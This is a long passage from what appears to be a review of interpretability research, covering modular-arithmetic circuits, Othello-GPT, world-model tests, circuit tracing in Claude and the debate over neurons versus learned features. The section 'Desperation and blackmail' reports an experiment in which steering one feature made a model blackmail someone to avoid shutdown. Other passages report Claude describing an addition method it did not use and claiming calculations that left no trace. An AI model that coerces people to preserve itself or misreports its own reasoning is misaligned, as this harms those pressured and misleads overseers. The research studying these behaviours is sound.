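Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks can solve the same sums in more than one way. They named the algorithm described above "the Clock". In networks whose attention heads had to weight both numbers equally, they found a different algorithm, "the Pizza". It also puts a and b on the circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. The midpoints for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the line.

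The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. If a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The score becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

For addition modulo 7 with k = 1, the first factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 5 + 1, so the second sum produces a much weaker signal. This formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, while the Clock formula accounted for about 75%. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of that network's circles, it got a third of the sums right. With three circles it got 91% right, because pairs of numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

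This worried people who hope that similar networks trained on similar data end up with similar circuits. If they don't, researchers may have to start again with every new model. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouping the neurons by frequency instead of examining them one at a time. In both networks, the neurons' inputs formed the flat disc that midpoints would produce. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

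*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), by much the same group, makes a broader claim. The group argues that all the known solutions work like the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it can only be 10. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the one that all the frequencies support. They predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments with many moduli fit this.

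These papers make a good case that the networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, but some differences remain. Zhong and colleagues had found that the score of the right answer depended more on the distance between a and b in the Pizza network than in the Clock (0.17 versus 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence). Part of the dispute is about how much two mechanisms can differ before they count as separate algorithms, which measurements can't settle.

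Researchers have also disagreed about networks trained on permutations. McCracken and colleagues report that one team proposed a single algorithm for all tasks of this type, and another team then found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions. In all of these cases, experts disagreed about what a tiny network was doing even though they had all of its weights and knew the true rule.

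*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition that all found the numbers arranged on a circle. At least one study did not. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights on sums with moduli up to 10 and found no clean circle in its number vectors, although its outputs had a periodic pattern when it succeeded.

Ootani mainly warns about studies that rely on a single run. Changing the number of processor threads, which affects only tiny rounding errors, switched 49 of 300 runs between success and failure, though the overall success rate did not detectably change. Three striking results from Ootani's own early runs, including a task that seemed impossible for the network, disappeared after more runs. The warning applies less to Nanda and colleagues, who repeated their main findings with other starting points and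 moduli.

### A board the model never sees

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns which square, because a disc may have changed colour several times during the game.

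Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "E3", and the network started with no information about the board, the discs or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy.

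To rule out memorisation, the group trained another copy without any game that starts with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

The group then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, got as few as 1.7% wrong. The same type of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained Othello-GPT, so the information about the board came from training.

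In the most convincing experiment, the researchers changed the network's internal record of the board. They picked a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there. If the network used this record, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. It did so with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edit worked just as well for boards that can't occur in a real game, with 0.06 errors on average, which memorised games could not explain.

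Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they looked for whether each disc was black or white. Othello-GPT instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. Adding a fixed vector to the activations was then enough to change the network's representation of the board, and this worked as well as the earlier, more complicated edits. A linear probe may therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong categories, even when the network represents the information linearly.

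Later studies looked for a representation of the board in other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found one in several other language models trained on the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) tested smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Even a one-layer network made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger networks. Editing the representation changed the moves accordingly in a four-layer network but not in the one-layer network, which held information about the board without using it to choose a move.

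### Many local rules

These experiments show that Othello-GPT has a record of the board and uses it, but not how it computes the board from the moves or the legal moves from the board. A person would work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time and flipping the trapped discs after each move.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a research programme in the summer of 2024, suggests that the network does something much messier. The researchers found a rule that applies to a single row. If someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, but it is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

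For legal moves, they found neurons that detect particular arrangements of discs. Of the 1,036 arrangements that make some move legal, single neurons in three of the middle layers recognised about three quarters almost perfectly, and each of these neurons was tied to one square. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which helps predict legal moves because corner moves are impossible at the start and common towards the end.

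The researchers' best guess is that Othello-GPT has only a large collection of such rules, though they could not rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm. They point out that a short program can play Othello without ever making an illegal move, while the network still makes a few despite its 25 million weights.

Nanda and colleagues had already found some evidence that the network uses more than one method. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT sometimes computes the correct list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may take a shortcut when few squares are empty, since most of them are then legal moves anyway. But editing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it was still using that representation.

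In the discussion below the report on heuristics, several commenters doubted that an efficient solution could look any different. A game can last 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers, so it cannot replay the moves one by one and has to do much of the work in parallel. One commenter compared the network to an ordinary program for checking legal moves. Someone who saw only the processor's operations would see a long series of local checks, and if the checks all ran at once, there would not even be an order from which to infer the algorithm.

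This is a good reason not to dismiss the network just because its parts are simple. The commenter also suggests making the issue precise by asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. If the neurons for one corner apply the same rule as those for another, the network has in effect copied one general rule many times. If the rules differ arbitrarily from square to square, "bag of heuristics" is the better description. The interim report does not settle which it is.

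Either way, the finding does not refute the earlier one. Li and colleagues later defined a world model by whether the network records the state of the board and uses it, which a network can do even if it computes the record from many rules of thumb. The finding would count against the stronger claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello in the compact form people use to state them.

There is evidence from chess that a network can look beyond the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on deep neural networks at the time. In some positions, the network represents the best moves later in the sequence, and these representations are crucial to its choice of the current move. Unlike Othello-GPT, Leela was trained to win, and its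 input already includes a token for each square of the board.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

In the Othello experiments, researchers looked inside the network for a state they expected to find. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) instead tested whether a model behaves as if it had one consistent picture of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, without showing them a map.

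The models did very well by the usual standards. Almost every turn they produced was possible, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current junction from the activations. The group then applied two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same junction and the destination is the same, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different junctions, the model should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. Models trained on efficient routes did badly on both tests. A model trained on random drives did much better, but it too often treated one junction as if it were two.

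Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the routes the models produced. It included streets that do not exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets. As a result, when the researchers forced detours, the models trained on efficient routes often failed to find another way to the destination, even though they had seemed to have learned the city's layout.

In 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues turned to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains all such orbits with one formula:

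force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the model had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little more to predict the force on a planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The formula they found looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

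The history of astronomy makes this less surprising. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and someone who knows the ellipse can predict a planet's next position without knowing what force acts on it. The model did not need Newton's law for the task it was trained on. But the experiment does refute the idea that very accurate prediction must mean a model has found the law behind the data.

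In the same study, the researchers gave Othello models a little training on new questions about the board. The models tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. This fits the original training task, which rewards a model for identifying legal moves, not for distinguishing boards. The result is also compatible with the earlier edits, since a model can use a record of the board to find legal moves without readily applying that record to a new question.

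Li and colleagues contrast their examination of a network's internals with behavioural approaches such as the taxi study. The two kinds of test gave different results on the taxi models, where a probe could find the junction but the routes did not fit together into one map. A probe checks one position at a time, so it can score well even if the model handles the same junction differently depending on how the taxi got there.

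### What decides between a rule and shortcuts

The training data matters most in these experiments. Ootani's small network learned to compute a·b + c·d modulo 10 almost perfectly when it was trained on 40% of all possible inputs, but it failed in all ten runs when it was trained on about 8%. Those failures therefore came from too little data rather than from the network's small size. Variety matters as well as quantity. Taxi models trained on random drives had a more consistent map than those trained on efficient routes, probably because efficient routes rarely show a driver recovering from a wrong turn. Othello-GPT made far fewer illegal moves when it learned from random games than from championship games (0.01% against 5.17%), but there were also far more random games, so that comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

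The share of successful runs also depended on weight decay, rising from 20% to 90% as Ootani increased it and then falling to zero. A moderate amount penalizes storing examples one by one, and too much presumably prevents the network from learning anything.

A network's architecture limits which solutions it can learn. Othello-GPT can't replay 60 moves in eight layers, and a one-layer version does not use its internal representation of the board. Zhong and colleagues found that the solution a network learned for modular addition depended partly on whether it could adjust its attention.

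Whether a network learns the rule also depends on what the training task rewards. Addition modulo 113 has one compact solution that works for every input, and no shortcut does nearly as well. But a taxi model can predict almost every turn correctly from fragmentary knowledge of local streets, and an orbit model can predict orbits without working out the forces, so learning the rule would barely improve either model's training score.

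A network can answer new cases correctly without having found a rule. Ootani split a larger calculation between two networks, each of which had to learn a part with few possible inputs. Together they succeeded in all ten runs, while a single network with the same amount of data failed in all ten. But the two networks had largely memorised their parts, and researchers who test only the final answers could easily mistake this for a general method.

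### From small networks to large models

The experiments on small models show that ordinary training can produce a general algorithm, or a record of a hidden state that the network uses, even though nobody programmed it and the data never showed it directly. This disproves the claim that a network trained on sequences can only store and recombine them. The experiments don't show whether a large language model uses a general algorithm, a record of a hidden state, or recombined sequences for any given task.

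Large language models are also trained under quite different conditions. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied was trained on the same 3,800 or so sums up to 40,000 times, whereas a large language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, and that text covers nowhere near 40% of all possible sentences. Language is full of rules that recur in countless sentences, and the early appearance of induction heads shows that large models learn some of them quickly, although the results on coverage from modular arithmetic would suggest that they should have trouble finding rules.

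A large model also has to do many things at once. Nanda and colleagues stress that their network needed only one circuit, that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their measures of progress apply only to the task they studied. Even Othello-GPT, which learned only one simple game, seems to combine several methods.

For most of what language models do, researchers have no known rules, like those of Othello, to check their explanations against. Arithmetic is an exception because the right method is known regardless of the model's size, and researchers have begun to trace how production models add.

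## Tracing computations inside production models

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces this computation from the prompt to the answer, and does the same for a question about state capitals, a rhyming couplet and several other tasks. Haiku had learned to do many things from ordinary text, so there was no guarantee that its computations would be as tidy as the algorithm in a small network that only adds.

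### How the tracing works

A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), explains the method. Single neurons in a model's MLP layers often respond to several unrelated things, so the group trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the same job with features that people can read more easily. A sparse autoencoder copies an activation. A transcoder instead reads what goes into the MLP layers and predicts what comes out of them. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

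(real MLP output − predicted MLP output)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where a larger λ means fewer active features but usually a worse copy. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average 235 of them are active at each token.

Haiku's transcoder is an imperfect copy, with a normalised error of 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect match. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in an 18-layer research model with transcoder features, the most probable next token stayed the same in about half of the cases. They tested this on prompts that the original model got right without being very confident.

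To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back whatever the features missed, as "error nodes", and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The output matches exactly only because these steps force it to. Nobody can interpret an error node or trace what caused it. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled letters, Claude refused, but the graph showed almost only error nodes at those letters, so the group could not trace the refusal back to its source.

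Copying the attention patterns also leaves them unexplained. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The method shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part of an induction head.

With attention fixed, one feature's influence on another is simple to calculate:

influence = activity of the first feature × weight between the two

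A feature's input is the sum of the influences on it, and the feature becomes active if that sum passes a threshold. In an example with invented numbers, a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and 1 from an error node, so half of its input comes from "Texas" and the sixth from the error node is unexplained. An **attribution graph** maps these influences from the tokens of the prompt, through the active features, to one output token.

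Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the group keeps only the parts that matter most for the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then label the features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

Feature labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature detected "a sum ending in 5", when it actually detected "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They noticed only because they could check the feature on every two-digit sum, and most concepts can't be checked that completely. Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The group wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The graph also contains only active features, so it doesn't show cases where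 Claude gives an answer because a feature was kept inactive.

The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers strengthen or suppress groups of features in Claude itself. In one check, the influence between two features in the graph predicted fairly well how removing one would affect the other (rank correlation 0.72). But a change that has nearly the right effect one layer later can have quite a different effect many layers later. The tests are also coarse, because the researchers usually change several features at once and choose the layers where the change has the most effect. The way they apply the changes also guarantees some agreement with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to what Claude then writes.

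Anthropic's researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those capture only a small part of what Claude does. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. The published cases, which come from the successful quarter, show that certain mechanisms exist in Claude, but not that its processing is typically so orderly, since the method may fail where the processing is messier.

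### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might work out the state and then recall that state's capital.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both activate "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these groups of features one at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude gave answers that were not capitals.

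The most telling test used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas. The researchers identified the features that represented California in the Oakland prompt. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". It could not have produced that answer from a memorised sentence about Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places other than American states, but some required a stronger intervention, so the mechanism may work best for states.

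Each step looks like a lookup, since Claude must have stored the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. But Claude joins these facts through an intermediate result that it never writes down, and the second step also works for other states, so Claude can answer questions that combine facts in new ways. Lindsey and colleagues also report a shortcut from the question to the answer alongside the two steps, so Claude may sometimes get such a question right mainly from memory.

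### Planning a rhyme

The Anthropic team expected Claude, which predicts one word at a time, to write rhyming verse by improvising until the end of the line and then choosing a word that rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature they had found in another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green". Making the same change at any other token had no effect on the last word.

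The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. The "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit, and suppressing these features changed that part of the line too. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. With "green" injected, Claude followed the opening line "There once was a bot named Claude" with "who tried to be helpful and green".

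The candidates seem to come from ordinary associations with sound and topic, and Claude then builds the line towards one of them. This is not a lookup, because Claude is very unlikely to have seen a line about a helpful green bot, and it is not simply a rule for rhyming, because "green" does not rhyme with "Claude". The chess network similarly represents later moves while choosing the current one. Calling this planning seems fair if the word means only that a goal chosen in advance shapes the steps towards it. The experiment doesn't show that Claude compares several complete lines or revises a bad plan.

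Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may have improvised the rest, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words Claude had planned.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude could not have learned every sum from examples, but it doesn't use the school method either. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths that run in parallel:

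1. A rough path combines "about 36" with "about 60" and arrives at "a sum near 92".
2. An exact path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at "the sum ends in 5".

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The rough path therefore only needs to be within about five of the correct answer for the last digit to determine it.

The exact path depends on features that work like entries in an addition table, such as the one for "6 + 9". Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. A feature becomes active when the total of its inputs is high enough. If one feature could detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers, it would be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But the inputs for those two sums have the same combined total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also be active for at least one of these, even though neither equals 5. The network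 therefore has to recognise particular pairs of digits before it can group the pairs that give the same result.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 left the rough path mostly intact, but Claude answered 98, as would be expected if the exact path had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, but Claude answered 91. The interventions confirm that the paths are separate, but they don't make every error predictable.

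Claude can also use the memorised fact behind the "6 + 9" feature in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature was active when Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so their sum, the year of publication, ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

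Claude's method of addition falls between looking up answers and following a general rule. It has memorised single-digit sums and combines them with estimates to solve far more sums than it has stored. Other researchers had described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics", but Ameisen and colleagues prefer "graph of heuristics" because the simple rules feed into more precise ones. They also cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers partly by size and partly by repeating patterns, like the waves that some small networks use to add. Some of Haiku's features, such as "starts with 95", do not fit a description in terms of waves.

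When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again with this question in mind and found the same parallel paths. The mismatch probably arose because Claude learned to explain sums from people's explanations but separately developed its own method of adding during training. Its explanation describes a correct way to add, but is not evidence of how Claude got 95.

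Claude explained one sum falsely, but its written reasoning sometimes matches its computation. When Claude wrote out the steps for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it.

### Desperation and blackmail

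Representations such as "Texas" and "ends in 5" are easy to check against a model's answer. It is harder to tell whether a representation of an abstract concept, such as an emotion, affects what a model does or only what it writes about. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe an experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 that uses a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone.

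Goel's group had several features that all seemed to represent desperation. When they strengthened one, Haiku resorted to blackmail, but strengthening any of the others had no effect. The feature that led to blackmail fed into later features about acting desperately, while the others fed into features about discussing desperation. So an abstract representation can change a model's behavior, at least in this scenario. The experiment doesn't show that the feature would become that strong on its own, or that Haiku feels anything.

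A feature's label can be unreliable. In another test, the group found two features that both seemed to mean "green". When they suppressed one, Claude's answer to a question about the colour of grass changed from green to red. Suppressing the other changed nothing until they asked for the web colour code for green, and then Claude gave the code for blue.

They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.7, groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to pick the one in each group that would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one affected. The groups were chosen to be confusing, but researchers usually label features from texts like these. The "Texas" label in the Dallas graph would therefore be much weaker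 evidence without the swap to California.

### Superposition and the case for autoencoders

All these experiments use learned features because many researchers believe that neurons are the wrong units of analysis. Their main reason is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network has more features than neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

Suppose a layer has to represent three features with only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. If one feature is active with strength 1, projecting the activation onto its direction gives 1, and projecting it onto either of the others gives cos 120°, or −0.5. Setting negative values to zero then recovers the correct values for all three features. But if two features are active with strength 1, their projections are each 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only when features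 are rarely active at the same time.

If this is how networks store features, a researcher can learn little from a single neuron. Each of the two numbers in the example responds to at least two of the three features. Real layers have thousands of numbers, so they have room for a vast number of directions that are almost perpendicular and therefore barely interfere with one another. In September 2022, Anthropic researchers published *Toy Models of Superposition*. According to the summary on their Transformer Circuits Thread, they built small networks in which they could fully understand how neurons come to respond to several features.

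A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a learned direction and each f is the strength of that feature. There are usually many more directions than numbers in x, but training pushes most of the strengths to zero for any given input. Researchers can then hope to read the few that remain.

The results were disappointing. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that a model with one layer's activations replaced by a leading autoencoder's copy usually predicted text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, broadly agreed but replied that converting the drop in performance into computing power is hard to do well. He still expected autoencoders to be useful.

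In 2025 his team found that autoencoders mostly did not help probes cope with unfamiliar data. This removes one practical reason for preferring autoencoder features to the model's own parts. It does not refute superposition, because features could really overlap and autoencoders could still be a poor way of separating them.

### The case for neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up too early on neurons as units of analysis. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP layers, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits were about a hundred times smaller. With a better method for finding the important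 neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which made the circuits roughly as compact as those built from autoencoder features.

They then repeated the Dallas experiment. Their automatic search found 257 important neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones in Claude, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing any one of these groups except "state" changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 questions about capitals, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

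Arora and colleagues probably provide the best independent support for Anthropic's account of the Dallas question. They used a different model and examined its neurons directly, so the intermediate step is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder. However, they chose the 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups they were looking for.

Cammarata's broader argument begins with the history of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a feature for cars in the image network InceptionV1 that seemed to be spread across neurons for dogs. They thought the network stored the feature this way so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses this combination, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network at the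 same size and on the same data, but with improvements that have since become common, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were.

Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started by detecting one thing and later came to detect related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Someone who sees only the final neuron may not notice how "iy" and "do it yourself" are related.

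Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can mean different things. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how much weight is given to weak activations and on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

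Tigges and colleagues tested similar ideas on another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. From the description alone, a second model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts 95% of the time. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

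These results are good evidence that strong activations have meanings that people can state. The 95% figure is less impressive because random texts are easy to rule out. Testing a neuron for Texas on texts about Oklahoma would be more informative. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

### One concept at a time

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to find the words that this vector promotes.

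One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B becomes active both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though the texts alone might make the neuron look mixed. An existing automatic description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron may still respond to unrelated texts at different times, so this result doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. The claim is narrower than Cammarata's and easier to test.

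The researchers also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. Facts are still spread across neurons, since researchers usually have to change many of them to make a model get one fact wrong. But those neurons mostly represent something related to the fact, so a researcher can interpret them one at a time.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features also tend to be worse than ordinary classifiers at detection. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons require no additional training.

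### Objections to the case for neurons

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoder's features with neurons, and the features did better on every measure, including how easy they were to interpret. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison included only neurons above a certain activation, and that Anthropic never published the simplest test, running the same tracing method on all the neurons.

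Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each has to keep per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still rises steeply, as it does in other families:

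| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, since a model could need 286,000 neurons that are each perfectly clear. But they suggest that a full explanation of a single token would be far too long for a person to read. Arora and colleagues make a similar point about their own circuits, which they say people can't easily follow without better ways of grouping neurons.

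inneratom-ai also found that the share in Goodfire's model depends on how one counts. Tigges and colleagues left untouched an expert that processes every token. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The router may make neurons look tidier, too. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, and simply grouping similar tokens had nearly the same effect. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

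Another objection is to the choice of texts. testingthewaters argues that an explanation is most useful when it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and would like to see tests on gibberish, attempts to get round safety training, and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. A description based on ordinary text might fail on the inputs that worry safety researchers.

Both sides may be partly right. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes that models use something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in the neurons. The residual stream has to carry information for every later layer, so saving space matters more there. Linsefors argues that if the neurons also compressed their features, the interference would create too much noise. If so, researchers could interpret single neurons, but would still need directions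 to understand the vectors that pass between layers.

### What the choice of units changes

If neurons are as readable as Goodfire believes, researchers can trace a computation in the model itself, without a substitute network or error nodes. They could also follow the same neurons across training checkpoints without training a new transcoder for each one. It would also mean that networks mostly group things that belong together, such as different uses of "John", which is closer to having concepts than grouping things arbitrarily.

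A neuron that is easy to interpret can be part of a lookup table or part of a rule. The "6 + 9" feature in Claude, for example, is very easy to interpret, and it is an entry in a memorised table. Whether a model looks up an answer or computes it depends on how its parts work together on new cases, which researchers can't learn by counting interpretable neurons.

If superposition affects the neurons after all, researchers will still need learned features, and their graphs will stay incomplete until the methods improve. The main results on Claude would hold however the features are best described, because the researchers made their changes in Claude itself, and it then answered "Sacramento" and wrote towards "green".

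The graphs are weaker evidence for what a model does *not* do than for what it does. The graph for 36 + 59 shows no sign of carrying the 1, but error nodes and fixed attention patterns hide part of the computation, which could include a weaker mechanism for carrying. Likewise, a graph that shows only memorised associations doesn't prove that Claude only looks things up, since the graph may have missed a general procedure.

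## Reportable and automatic processing in language models

When Claude added 36 and 59, it used one method but described another, so it can't report everything it computes. If its processing is divided the way people's is, it should still be able to report some of its internal states and use them deliberately, while its routine processing doesn't depend on those states.

### Injected concepts

A model's reports about its own thoughts are weak evidence, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. In October 2025, Anthropic researchers tried to address this problem with concept injection. They added the activation pattern for a concept, such as lightning, while the model was running. They also told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it, and asked what it noticed. The researchers knew which concept they had added, and the model could not infer it from the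 text.

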